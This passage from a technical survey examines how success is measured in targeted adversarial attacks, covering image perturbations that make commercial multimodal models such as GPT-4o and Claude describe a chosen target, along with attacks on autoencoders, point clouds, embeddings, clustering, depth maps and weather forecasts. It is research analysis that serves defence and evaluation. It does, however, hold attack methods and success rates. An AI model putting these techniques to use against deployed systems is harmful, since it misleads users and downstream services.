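| All keywords | 3% | 12% | 13% |
| Similarity above 0.3 | 26% | 82% | 95% |

The success rate of over 90 per cent in the paper's title matches the last row. With the same pictures, an attacker who needs every keyword to match succeeds 13 per cent of the time. Raising the budget from 8 to 16 adds 13 percentage points to the success rate by similarity but only one to the rate for all keywords. A larger budget therefore seems to make more descriptions match the target's general theme, but hardly any more match all its details. The reasoning model o1 was no safer than GPT-4o, with success rates of 94 per cent by similarity and 20 per cent for all keywords. Claude 3.5 was much harder to attack, with rates of 29 and 3 per cent.

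Keyword matching depends on who chose the keywords, and a literal search would miss "child" when the keyword is "kid". Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to match words by meaning and checked a fifth of the results by hand. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also accepts synonyms from a dictionary database. The criterion doesn't always affect which attack does best. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) introduces an attack that beat earlier ones on three commercial models whether it had to match one, two or all three keywords.

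The similarity threshold needs the same scrutiny. In the instructions that Nie and colleagues publish for their language-model judge, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean that two descriptions share a general theme but aren't very similar. Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 mean the same subject with missing details or a different perspective, and only scores above 0.7 mean that the core meaning agrees. If the judge in the M-Attack experiments used a similar scale, a threshold of 0.3 would accept a description of a different scene on the same theme.

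Researchers have since moved to stricter thresholds. Nie and colleagues used 0.5 and reran M-Attack on ten commercial models, all newer than GPT-4o. It succeeded on 36.2 per cent of pictures on average. At a threshold of 0.7, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reports success rates for M-Attack of between 11.2 and 28.5 per cent on three closed reasoning models. These models differ from those in the original experiments, so the threshold explains only part of the fall from 95 per cent.

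Stronger attacks have made up much of the difference. O-Attack, by Nie and colleagues, uses several late layers of the image encoders, not just the last, and randomly switches off parts of the encoders so that the perturbation doesn't depend on the quirks of any one of them. At the 0.5 threshold, it succeeded on 77.1 per cent of pictures across the ten models, including 77.2 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 81.6 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In tests on six of the models, the average success rate rose from 47.7 per cent with a budget of 8 to 67.3 per cent at 12 and 81.4 per cent at 16. More reasoning gave no reliable protection. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64 per cent of the time without reasoning and 70 per cent with high reasoning.

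An attack can count as a success at 0.5 even when the answer still describes much of the original picture. In one of their examples, the original shows a motorboat and the target shows sheep in a field. Several models described sheep in a truck, and some mentioned the Yamaha name from the boat. The judge's instructions are to ignore minor differences and accept extra information that doesn't contradict the other description, so such answers could well pass. They might be good enough for an attacker who wants a picture search to return sheep, but not for one who wants the model to report a field with no vehicle in it.

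Counting every wrong description as a success would be an even looser standard. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports separately how often an attack fools the model and how often it reaches the target. M-Attack fooled UniDiffuser, a model that can caption pictures, 73.3 per cent of the time but reached the target only 23.1 per cent.

The same experiments also give the average similarity between the model's caption and the target text, computed with CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a common space. Captions of unaltered pictures already averaged 0.42, so a useful threshold for success would have to be higher. Average similarity and success rate can rank attacks differently. An attack called MF-it had a higher average similarity than one called OPS (0.67 against 0.63) but a lower success rate (48.2 per cent against 52.3).

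## Reconstructions and embeddings: outputs without labels

Some models return a rebuilt photograph, a 3D shape or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a picture. These outputs have no label for an experimenter to check. Their values can only be nearer to the target or further from it, whereas each letter in a transcript or pixel in a label map either matches the target or doesn't. Most of the evidence comes from autoencoders, where experiments have given conflicting results on whether an attacker should aim at the output or at the latent code it is decoded from.

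### Two ways to attack an autoencoder

An autoencoder compresses a picture into a latent code and rebuilds the picture from it. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and the number is drawn at random from the distribution they define. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises distributions that stray far from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty keeps the codes close together, so a random code usually decodes to a plausible picture.

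An attacker who wants the target picture t has two options, written here as weighted sums:

- output attack: minimise d(f(x + δ), t) + C‖δ‖
- latent attack: minimise Δ(e(x + δ), e(t)) + C‖δ‖

Here e is the encoder and Δ compares two latent codes. If the codes match exactly, the decoder produces the same output for both pictures, so the latent attack aims at f(t), which the model can certainly produce. The attack is also faster because it needs only the encoder. In the experiments of Kos and colleagues, 1,000 latent attacks took about 4 minutes and 1,000 output attacks took 12 to 15 minutes.

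Distance between latent codes can mislead, because two close codes can produce pictures that are far apart. Suppose a decoder multiplies the first latent number by 10 and the second by 0.1. An error of 0.1 in either number puts the codes at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1, but it shifts the output by 1 if the error is in the first number and by only 0.01 if it is in the second.

For variational autoencoders, the Kullback–Leibler divergence partly corrects this. When the altered picture and the target have the same σ for a latent number, that number contributes

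(μ_a − μ_t)² / (2σ²)

where μ_a and μ_t are the two means. A gap of 0.5 counts as 0.125 if σ is 1 and as 12.5 if σ is 0.1. A small σ means that the encoder specifies the number precisely, usually because the decoder relies on it. The divergence therefore gives most weight to the numbers that affect the output most, which may be why it worked better than ℓ2 when Tabacof and colleagues attacked variational autoencoders.

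### Closeness in proportion to distortion

Tabacof and colleagues targeted the latent code after their attacks on the output had only blurred the picture. Their autoencoders had 20 latent numbers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 100 for photographs of street numbers (SVHN).

The latent attack worked, but distortions about as small as those that mislead classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged, and getting very close to the target took heavy distortion. By tuning the constant C by hand, the researchers found some compromises in which the input still resembled the original and the output resembled the target. The output moved closer to the target in proportion to the added distortion. The researchers had hoped to find a point where a little extra distortion would suddenly bring it much closer, but they did not. Variational autoencoders were slightly more resistant than ordinary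 ones, and the models for digits were much more resistant than those for street numbers.

In their attacks on classifiers, the probability of the target class did jump, while its logit rose almost linearly with the distortion. With two classes, if the target's logit leads by s, its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). As s goes from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, the probability goes from 2 to 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent, so the middle half of the distortion produces 76 of the 96 percentage points gained.

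Tabacof and colleagues conclude that this last conversion helps the attacker. But it can't be the main reason classifiers are easier to attack, because the target class wins as soon as s passes zero, whether or not s is converted into a probability. Their digit models also treat each pixel as a probability, which such models normally compute with the same S-shaped function, yet the trade-off was still nearly linear. A more likely reason is that reaching a class requires only one difference to change sign, while reaching a picture requires hundreds of pixels to take particular values.

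### A classifier as judge

Kos and colleagues compared three attacks, mostly on a VAE-GAN, a variational autoencoder whose decoder is also trained as the generator of a GAN.

- In the classifier attack, the attacker trains a classifier on the model's latent codes and perturbs the picture until this classifier returns the target class.
- In the output attack, the attacker minimises the model's own reconstruction loss between f(x + δ) and f(t).
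- In the latent attack, the attacker minimises the ℓ2 distance between the two latent codes.

On handwritten digits, the classifier attack reduced the attached classifier's accuracy to zero, and every wrong answer was the class the attacker wanted. But when the target was the digit 0, the decoder rebuilt only some of the altered digits as 0s, so the attack changed the classifier's label more reliably than the picture the receiver sees. The classifier sometimes gave a confident label to a latent code far from any in its training data, and the decoder couldn't turn such a code into a plausible digit.

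To count successes automatically, Kos and colleagues therefore had the same classifier judge the output picture instead of the altered input:

1. Run the altered picture through the model to get the output picture.
2. Feed the output picture back into the encoder.
3. Classify the new latent code.

They report that this loop improved the classifier's accuracy against their attacks by 60 per cent on average. From the resulting labels they calculate two success rates:

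AS_ignore-target = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ]

AS_target = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = cᵢ]

Here ŷᵢ is the label of output picture i, yᵢ is the true class of the original and cᵢ is the class the attacker wanted. The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Pictures that already belong to the target class are excluded, so an attack that does nothing scores 0 as long as the classifier labels ordinary reconstructions correctly.

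The second rate can be much lower than the first. When the classifier attack aimed for a 4, the outputs often stopped looking like the original digit, but most of them looked like a 5. Even the second rate measures only whether the output belongs to the target class, so when the target is one specific zero, any recognisable zero counts as a success. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues make this objection and add that the method works only for labelled data.

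Between the latent and output attacks, the winner depended on the pictures. The middle columns give the root mean square perturbation on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Pictures | Latent attack | Output attack | Closer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.105 | 0.131 | about equal |
| Street numbers (SVHN) | 0.051 | 0.043 | latent attack |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.088 | 0.081 | output attack |

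On street numbers, with one particular zero as the target, about 85 of 100 latent attacks produced convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 output attacks. But the latent attack also changed the input by 19 per cent more. Using the same weighting constant for both attacks doesn't make the comparison fair, because the constant weighs the perturbation against two different losses with different scales. Kos and colleagues also examined 12 latent attacks by eye. Eleven gave a zero, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros and two more could pass for either a zero or the original digit, so part of the success came from changing what the input showed.

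Faces have no natural classes, so Kos and colleagues judged the face results by eye. The latent attack reproduced most target faces very well, but the output attack reproduced them even better and with a smaller perturbation. Their summary says the latent attack consistently gave the best results, but this holds only for the digits and street numbers.

### When attacking the latent code fails

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran both attacks on a wider range of models, including DRAW, a variational autoencoder that builds its output in several steps, using an attention mechanism to work on one part of the picture at a time. The table gives the area under the distortion–distortion curve, multiplied by 100 and averaged over digits, street numbers and faces. Higher values mean more resistance to attack.

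| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain variational autoencoder | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional variational autoencoder | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, with attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 |

Attacking the latent code works slightly better on average for the first four models, but far worse for DRAW with attention at 16 steps. An experimenter who attacked only the latent code would therefore conclude that DRAW with attention is almost immune.

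A score of 95 reflects the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the model. An attacker can submit the target picture itself, which has a distortion of 1 and a normalised distance of 0. Leaving the original input unchanged gives a distortion of 0 and a normalised distance of 1. Since Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues join their points with straight lines, these two inputs alone give an area of 50. The latent attack did much worse, even though one of its 51 weighting constants was zero and so did not penalise distortion. The search must have missed inputs that anyone could have supplied. The output attack's 47 is barely better than 50, so a stronger attack might well lower it.

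The failure has two plausible causes, though the researchers tested neither. DRAW's encoder produces a new code at every step, based partly on what is already on the canvas, so the attacker has to match a chain of 16 codes in which early differences affect later ones. The codes are also random, but L-BFGS-B, the optimiser in these experiments, works best when the same input always gives the same loss.

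The choice of attack also affects which design looks safer. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that painting in steps and attention both add resistance, and they average the two attacks in part of their analysis. On that average, the 16-step model without attention scores 51 and the plain autoencoder 26. But an attacker can pick whichever attack works better on each model, and the two models' lower scores are 26 and 25. Attention still helps by this measure, raising the 16-step model's lower score from 26 to 47.

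### Why the studies disagree

The output attack's gradient passes back through the decoder, which can shrink it. In the example with multipliers of 10 and 0.1, suppose both outputs are 1 short of the target. The first latent number has to move by 0.1 and the second by 10, but the gradient of the squared distance is 100 times larger for the first. With a step size that fixes the first output in one step, gradient descent would need about 7,000 steps to halve the error in the second. A latent attack compares the codes directly, so it gives both numbers equal weight.

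Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, argue that such fading makes autoencoders look more robust than they are. Their untargeted attack, GRILL, tries to ruin the output by maximising

(change in the output) × (sum of the changes at the intermediate layers)

By the product rule, the gradient of this loss has two parts. One is the output's gradient multiplied by the layers' changes, and the other is the layers' gradients multiplied by the output's change. When the first part shrinks in the decoder, the second part still gives the attack a direction, and it grows as the output gets worse.

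In tests that used a single perturbation for all pictures, an earlier version called ALMA did 40 per cent more damage to one variational autoencoder than the best existing attack did. The increase was 69 per cent for a larger model, NVAE, and 12 per cent for a diffusion-based autoencoder. Fading gradients may also explain why the output attacks of Tabacof and colleagues failed, but Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues didn't test targeted attacks.

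Another difference that matters is that Kos and colleagues aimed their output attack at f(t), whereas Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues aimed theirs at t itself. But aiming at t can't have ruined the earlier output attacks, because on plain variational autoencoders Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues did almost as well with the output attack as with the latent one.

They also measured success by the ℓ2 distance to t, the same quantity their output attack minimised. A blurred output can score well on that measure, though a person might prefer the latent attack's result. This could explain small differences in the table, but probably not the gap between 95 and 47. When they compared example pictures for DRAW, the researchers also judged the output attack more successful. But they found no attack on any model that reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input.

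Anyone testing an autoencoder should therefore run both attacks on every pair of pictures, allow the same perturbation budget and keep the better result.

### Shapes made of points

A point cloud describes a 3D shape as a set of points on its surface, in no particular order. Comparing the first point of one cloud with the first point of another would be meaningless, since shuffling the list changes nothing about the shape. The Chamfer distance instead matches each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud:

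CD(X, Y) = (1/|X|) Σ_x min_y ‖x − y‖² + (1/|Y|) Σ_y min_x ‖y − x‖²

The first term penalizes points of X that are far from Y, and the second penalizes parts of Y that X leaves uncovered. Because several points can share a nearest neighbour, the distance ignores how densely the points cover the surface. For example, the clouds {0, 1} and {0, 0, 0, 1} on a line have a Chamfer distance of zero. Stray points also have little effect. In a cloud of 2,048 points, one point half a unit off the surface adds only 0.00012. The distance doesn't obey the triangle inequality because it uses squares.

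Lang, Kotlicki and Avidan (2020), in *Geometric Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Clouds*, attacked an autoencoder for shapes such as tables, cars and aeroplanes. They used 3,900 pairs of a source shape and a target class, and reported the remaining distance relative to the model's own copy of the target:

relative error = CD(f(x + δ), t) / CD(f(t), t)

A value of 1 means that the output is as close to the target as the model's normal reconstruction of it.

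| | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance from altered input to source, × 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Chamfer distance from output to target, × 1,000 | 1.40 | 0.63 |
| Relative error | 2.16 | 1.11 |
| Outputs that a classifier assigns to the target class | 45.8% | 55.3% |
| Relative error on a retrained copy of the model | 5.70 | 7.51 |

Here the output attack does better on every measure except the last, with a smaller change to the input. Its outputs were also far from the source shape, at 9.64 on the same scale. The latent attack transferred better to other autoencoders, perhaps because it doesn't depend on the decoder of the model it was made for. But both attacks transferred badly, and the resulting shapes were often hybrids of source and target.

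The class labels make the output attack look weaker than it was. The classifier recognised only 64.6 per cent of the model's reconstructions of the clean targets, so the attack's 55.3 per cent is fairly close to the best result it could be expected to achieve. Recognition of the clean targets was low because Lang and colleagues chose targets close to the source, which tend to be unusual examples of their class. For every source they tried the five nearest shapes in the target class and kept the best result. This choice of target contributed more to the attack's success than any other part of the method, so an attacker who needs one specific shape should expect a larger error.

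As with the digits, an attack that fooled a classifier had little effect on the reconstruction. Lang and colleagues took shapes that an existing attack had altered to make a point-cloud classifier output the target class, and passed them through the autoencoder. The reconstructions looked like the original shapes, and the attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent.

Whether a defence appears to work can also depend on whether it is judged by labels or by geometry. Removing the points that most influence the latent code raised the share of attacked shapes that the classifier assigned to their original class from 11.4 to 80.7 per cent, but the output was still about three times as far from the source shape as an ordinary reconstruction. In one example, a table recovered by the defence still had a top shaped like a sofa seat. Such an output might be good enough for sorting furniture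 but not for a robot arm placing a glass on the table.

### Compressed photographs

Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, attacked compressors built to handle full-size photographs. Most of their work concerns untargeted damage, but they also tried an output attack aimed at f(t). At each step, their attack loss is

- the mean squared perturbation, if it is at or above the limit ε
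- the mean squared distance from the output to f(t), otherwise

The search moves toward the target until the perturbation reaches the limit, then shrinks the perturbation and resumes. On handwritten digits, the outputs came to look more like the target digit than the original. Chen and Ma thought a whole large photograph would be too difficult a target, so for street scenes they changed only the number on a car's licence plate and gave errors in the background a tenth of the weight.

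The altered plates also came out closer to the target, but the only evidence is example pictures, with no success rate or remaining distance. A text reader would be a natural way to check the results, because a plate with one wrong character may look very close to the target and still identify a different car.

### Embeddings with unknown uses

Many companies download a ready-made encoder, which turns pictures into embeddings, and add a small model to classify or search the pictures. An attacker can download the same encoder without knowing how the company will use it. The attacker therefore treats the embedding as the output and tries to alter a picture so that its embedding matches that of a chosen picture. Attacks on vision-language models that start from freely available image encoders use the same idea.

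Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, call the chosen picture the threat image. If E is the encoder and x_t the threat image, their condition for success is

‖E(x + δ) − E(x_t)‖₂ ≤ η subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

so η is the tolerance. They call it a small constant and give no value. A number would be hard to carry over anyway, because different encoders produce embeddings of different lengths.

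Cosine similarity avoids the problem of scale. It is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), and equals 1 when they point the same way. For embeddings scaled to length 1 the two measures are interchangeable, because

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

If embeddings are scaled to unit length, requiring a cosine of at least 0.9 is the same as setting the distance tolerance η to √0.2, or about 0.45. Without the scaling, the two criteria can differ a lot. The embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 but are 5 apart, and a downstream model that uses their length could treat them differently. Choosing either threshold requires reference values from ordinary pictures, such as the typical distance between two photographs of the same object and between photographs of unrelated objects.

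Even a well-anchored η doesn't guarantee success unless it is 0, in which case every downstream model gives the same answer for both pictures. At any larger value, some model could still tell them apart. Suppose a company's classifier chooses between two labels using a linear score whose weights have ℓ2 length 4, and the threat image gets its label by a margin of 2. By the same duality argument as for perturbation budgets, every embedding less than 2/4 = 0.5 from the threat image's embedding gets the same label. An attacker who doesn't know the classifier can't calculate this distance, so it makes sense to get as close as the budget allows.

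Lei and colleagues do this by training a generator, a network that makes a separate perturbation for each picture. Its loss is twice the ℓ2 distance between the embeddings plus the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. They tested it on encoders trained with ten methods, most of which learn from unlabelled pictures. An attack counted as a success if a downstream classifier gave the altered picture the same label as the threat image. This criterion is stricter than the one used for earlier attacks on such encoders, where any wrong label was enough. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes a defence designed against untargeted attacks of this kind.

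The average success rate across the ten encoders ranged from 61 to 100 per cent, depending on which pictures the attacker and the company used. It was lowest when the generator was trained on CIFAR10 and the downstream task used a different collection of animal photographs. In that case, success ranged from 21 to 98 per cent across encoders. Roughly 10 per cent of the pictures already belong to the target class. Lei and colleagues, unlike Kos and colleagues, don't exclude these, so the success rate would be about 10 per cent even with unaltered pictures.

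That baseline helps in reading their comparison of attack losses on six encoders and two downstream tasks:

| Attack loss | Success rates |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | 73 to 100% |
| Cosine distance | 0 to 100% |
| InfoNCE | 10 to 12% |

InfoNCE, a loss that pulls matching pairs of embeddings together and pushes all others apart, did no better than leaving the pictures alone. This makes sense because the attack has to bring every picture to the same point and has nothing to push apart. Cosine distance succeeded every time in five of the twelve cases and never in four. Never succeeding is worse than doing nothing, so in those four cases the attack must have moved even pictures of the target class to another class.

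Lei and colleagues suggest that cosine distance fails because it ignores the length of the embedding. That would explain the failures, but not the case in which cosine distance scored 100 per cent and ℓ2 only 73. Results this erratic may also depend on how well a particular training run went, and repeated runs would show whether they do.

The attack often survived changes to the encoder. When the company retrained the encoder along with its classifier, average success across three sets of attacker pictures was still between 84 and 100 per cent, depending on the encoder. Attacks made for one encoder and tried on another succeeded between 4 and nearly 100 per cent of the time. In picture search, which uses no downstream classifier, average success was between 80 and 100 per cent. Using one shared perturbation instead of a separate one for each picture reduced average success on CIFAR10 from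 almost 100 to 35 per cent.

### Groups without names

A clustering algorithm sorts items into groups but gives the groups no meaningful names. If it labels four items 1122 on one run and 2211 on another, it has produced the same partition both times, with the first two items together and the last two together. Comparing the results label by label would still give the largest possible distance, because all four labels differ.

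A suitable distance is instead the share of item pairs that one partition groups together and the other separates. Four items make six pairs. The partitions 1122 and 2211 agree on all six, so their distance is 0. The partitions 1122 and 1112 disagree on three, because the third item is grouped with the fourth in one and with the first two in the other, so their distance is 0.5.

Some pairs agree by chance, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

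ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) of two partitions of the same items is (S − E)/(M − E), where S is the number of pairs of items that are together in both partitions. If a pairs are together in the first partition and b in the second, out of P pairs in all, then E = ab/P is the number expected by chance to be together in both, and M = (a + b)/2. For the cluster labels 1122 and 2211, S and M are both 2, so the index is 1. For 1122 and 1112, S and E are both 1, so the index is 0, no better than chance. An attacker can use 1 − ARI as the output distance.

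*Sonic* (2024) describes an untargeted attack that uses this kind of measure. The attacker controls some of the data and alters it, within a limit on each value, to minimise the similarity between the clusterings before and after the attack. The paper lists the ARI among the similarity measures. The attack also penalises the number of values altered.

An attacker with a target partition minimises the distance to it instead. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2018) calls one version an obfuscation attack. The attacker picks a target partition that places the samples they want to hide inside existing groups. They then change those samples to bring the algorithm's output as close as possible to the target. The budget is the largest distance any of these samples may move.

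The tolerance for such an attack has to be very small. Suppose 1,000 items form two groups of 495 and a separate group of 10, which the attacker wants to hide in one of the large groups. The original clustering differs from the target in only 10 × 495 = 4,950 of the 499,500 pairs, those between the 10 items and the large group they should join. The distance is therefore just under 0.01 before the attacker does anything. If the experimenter counts only the pairs that link one of the 10 items to one of the other 990, the starting distance is 0.5 and progress is much easier to see.

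## Depth, motion and weather maps: continuous outputs with partial targets

A depth map gives the distance from the camera to every point in a picture. An optical flow map gives the motion of every pixel between two video frames, and a weather forecast gives the temperature, wind or rain at every point of a grid. All three are fields of real numbers, and an attacker often cares about only a small part. A grain trader may want a false forecast of heavy rain over Iowa and no change elsewhere, since a forecast that looked odd everywhere would attract attention. The target output is then partial, with new values in one region and the model's clean output in the rest.

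### Two errors instead of one

Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, an attack on weather forecasting models, measure the two parts separately. If S is the set of places and times that the attacker wants to change,

in-target error = Σ |f(x + δ)ᵢ − tᵢ| over all i in S

off-target error = Σ |f(x + δ)ᵢ − tᵢ| over all i outside S

Outside S the target equals the clean forecast f(x), so the off-target error is zero before the attack and can only grow. The attacker tries to reduce the in-target error, which starts high.

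Suppose a forecast covers 1,000 towns and the attacker wants it to be 10 degrees warmer in ten of them. The average errors, in degrees, might be:

| Attack | In target | Off target | Whole map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Warms the right ten towns, and ten others by 10 degrees | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Warms the right ten towns by 5 degrees | 5 | 0 | 0.05 |

The whole-map average gives the same score to an attack that failed completely and to one that succeeded but also added a second heatwave. It gives the best score to an attack that went only halfway. Even the off-target average can mislead, because 0.10 might mean large errors in ten towns or an error of a tenth of a degree everywhere. The largest off-target error would distinguish these two cases.

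### Motion and depth

For optical flow, the usual output distance is the average end-point error. The motion of each pixel is an arrow (u, v), and the error is the distance between the tips of the predicted arrow and the target arrow:

EPE = (1/N) Σ √((u − u_t)² + (v − v_t)²)

Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, used two targets, zero flow (nothing seems to move) and the reverse of the original flow. They capped the L2 norm of the perturbation and, within that limit, brought the predicted flow as close to the target as they could.

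The reversed flow is always twice as far from the original flow as zero flow is. A pixel with the flow (6, 8) moves 10 pixels, so it starts 10 from the zero target and 20 from the reversed one. If an attack changes the flow to (3, 4), the errors are 5 and 15, so the attack has covered half the distance to the zero target and a quarter of the distance to the reversed one. For the zero target, the starting error is the average speed in the scene, so a slow scene gives a small error even if the attack does nothing.

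*Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (Wong, Cicek and Soatto, 2020) attacks networks that estimate depth from a single photograph. Its perturbations make the network predict that the whole scene is nearer or farther, output the depth map of a different scene, or omit chosen objects while keeping the rest of the scene in place.

Rescaling and removal need different tolerances, just as the empty street and the missing pedestrian did. Researchers often measure depth errors relative to the target depth. If the target is the clean map scaled up by 10 per cent, the relative error before the attack is 9.1 per cent. Suppose instead that the attacker wants to remove a car 10 metres away, which covers 2 per cent of the pixels and has a background 40 metres away. Before the attack, the relative error on the car is 75 per cent, but the average over the whole map is only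 1.5 per cent. A tolerance of 2 per cent would therefore be demanding for rescaling, but the clean map would already meet it for removal.

Recent attacks on weather forecasts face further difficulties because the forecasts run over several days, meteorologists have a good idea of what weather can look like, and a change in one place tends to spread to others.

### Building a false forecast

Deng, Galib and colleagues build each target from the clean forecast. They pick a location and a time step near the middle of the forecast, then draw a new value. For temperature, the new value is 9 to 10 degrees above the clean forecast if that forecast is below the median of the data, and 9 to 10 degrees below it otherwise. They then spread the shift s over the neighbouring time steps:

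shift at step k = s · exp(−(k − k₀)² / σ²)

where k₀ is the chosen step and σ sets the width. With a shift of 10 degrees and a σ of 2, the neighbouring steps shift by 7.8 degrees, those two steps away by 3.7 and those four steps away by 0.2. On global data, the shift also extends to the eight surrounding grid cells and shrinks with distance. On North American data it stays at a single city.

Smoothing removes sudden jumps, but the target may still be implausible. For rain, a forecast below the 95th percentile gets a new value between that percentile (0.44 kilograms per square metre) and the highest value in the data (10.2). The 99th percentile is only 1.05, so if the draw is uniform, about 94 per cent of these targets exceed it. Most attacks on rain would then aim for an almost unprecedented downpour, which the model may be unable to forecast for any reasonable input.

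A successful attack has to satisfy three criteria:

- Faithfulness means low in-target and off-target errors.
- Closeness means a small total change to the input.
- Realistic structure means that the altered input keeps the original's patterns in space and time.

For patterns in space, the researchers use Moran's I, which is high when nearby places have similar values and near zero when values are scattered at random. For patterns in time, they use the correlation between a location's values and its own values some steps earlier. They report how much the attack changes each statistic. Closeness and realistic structure are measured only on the input, so apart from the smoothing, nothing tests whether the false forecast looks like real weather.

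### Hiding the change in fine detail

FABLE alters the input through a wavelet transform, which separates broad patterns from fine detail. The simplest version, the Haar transform, takes two neighbouring values a and b and replaces them with

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

For temperatures of 20 and 22 degrees, adding √2 to the first coefficient gives 21 and 23, so the whole area gets warmer. Subtracting √2 from the second coefficient instead gives 19 and 23, which increases the difference between the two places without changing their average. Applying the transform along time, latitude and longitude gives eight bands of coefficients, ranging from smooth in every direction to detailed in every direction.

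The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Rebuild the input from the current coefficients and clip every value to within ε of the original.
2. Run the forecasting model.
3. Compute the attack loss, which is the root mean square distance from the whole forecast to the target plus a small penalty on changes to the coefficients.
4. Move the coefficients in the direction that lowers the loss.

The penalty has a weight of 0.8 for bands that are detailed in one direction, 0.5 for two directions and 0.2 for all three, which steers the attack towards changing fine detail. The description of the smoothest band is inconsistent. The discussion of running time implies that the attack doesn't change this band, but the pseudocode updates it and the loss doesn't penalise changes to it, which would make it the band the attack could change most freely.

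Two theorems support the preference for detail. The first is that, under the same cap on the coefficients, changing only the detail has a smaller worst-case effect on the correlations over time if the detail coefficients are smaller in total than the smooth ones. The second is that smaller changes to the coefficients change the input less, which is true by construction because the Haar transform preserves length.

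The attack loss averages squared error over the whole map, and such an average can hide a failed attack. This is less of a problem when optimizing the attack than when judging its success, because squaring gives large errors in the target region heavy weight.

### How close FABLE came

The tests used two forecasting models, CLCRN for North America and FourCastNet for the world. The North American data had daily values at 1,320 locations, and each attack aimed at one of ten large cities, with 4,800 attacks per variable. The global data had six-hourly values at 2,048 locations, with 3,000 attacks per variable. Every forecast had 12 time steps.

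The table compares FABLE with three other attacks. ALA is an earlier method that takes many gradient steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. The projected gradient attack comes from Heinrich and colleagues. The noise attack tries random perturbations and keeps the one whose forecast is closest to the target. Errors are summed over all the relevant values and measured in standard deviations of the data.

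| Data | Error | FABLE | ALA | Projected gradient | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, North America | In target | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 2.2 |
| | Off target | 1.3 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 288 |
| Rain, North America | In target | 69.4 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 69.0 |
| | Off target | 60.9 | 146.8 | 144.0 | 5,143 |
| Temperature, global | In target | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 37.6 |
| | Off target | 21.6 | 14.5 | 36.6 | 6,237 |
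| Sunlight, global | In target | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 61.7 |
| | Off target | 34.1 | 40.4 | 84.5 | 13,700 |

On North American temperature, FABLE came about as close to the target as ALA and disturbed the rest of the forecast about half as much, as intended. On rain, its in-target error was no better than random noise's, and even the best attacks were only about 9 per cent better than noise. FABLE's low off-target error on rain is therefore little evidence of success, since an attack that does nothing has an off-target error of zero.

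On global temperature, ALA had smaller errors than FABLE both in and off target, although Deng, Galib and colleagues write that FABLE's off-target error is consistently smaller. FABLE's advantage there was that it changed the input less than half as much as ALA on average. Across four variables and five measures, FABLE came first 11 times, but never on in-target error.

If the target region includes all nine cells and 12 time steps (108 values), the global temperature errors convert to an average miss of about 0.6 degrees for FABLE and 0.1 for ALA. FourCastNet's ordinary error is 1.8 degrees, so both attacks brought its forecast closer to the false target than it usually is to the real weather. Outside the target region, the average error was about 0.02 degrees for FABLE and 0.01 for ALA.

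All the attacks had a generous perturbation cap of 2.5 standard deviations, which would allow a single global temperature to change by more than 50 degrees. The average change was far smaller, about 0.2 degrees for FABLE, but an average can hide a few conspicuous values in the input, just as it can in the output.

On North American temperature, increasing the penalty on the coefficients tenfold shrank the input change to about a fifth of its size and raised the in-target error by only 17 per cent. Another tenfold increase shrank the change to a quarter of that and left the in-target error 46 per cent above the original. An attacker worried about detection might well prefer one of these settings. At the standard setting, a detector called an isolation forest flagged 95 per cent of FABLE's altered global temperature inputs, although about a third of its alarms were false.

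### A fabricated event without a reported distance

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, also attacked FourCastNet, in a version that forecasts 20 variables on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. They minimised

‖f(x + δ) − t‖₂²

where the output is the forecast for 24 hours ahead and t is the state of the atmosphere 120 hours ahead. This is a neat way to get a plausible target, because the temperatures, winds and pressures in it belong together. It also means that the clean forecast may already be close to the target in much of the world, since five days rarely turn a desert into a cold place.

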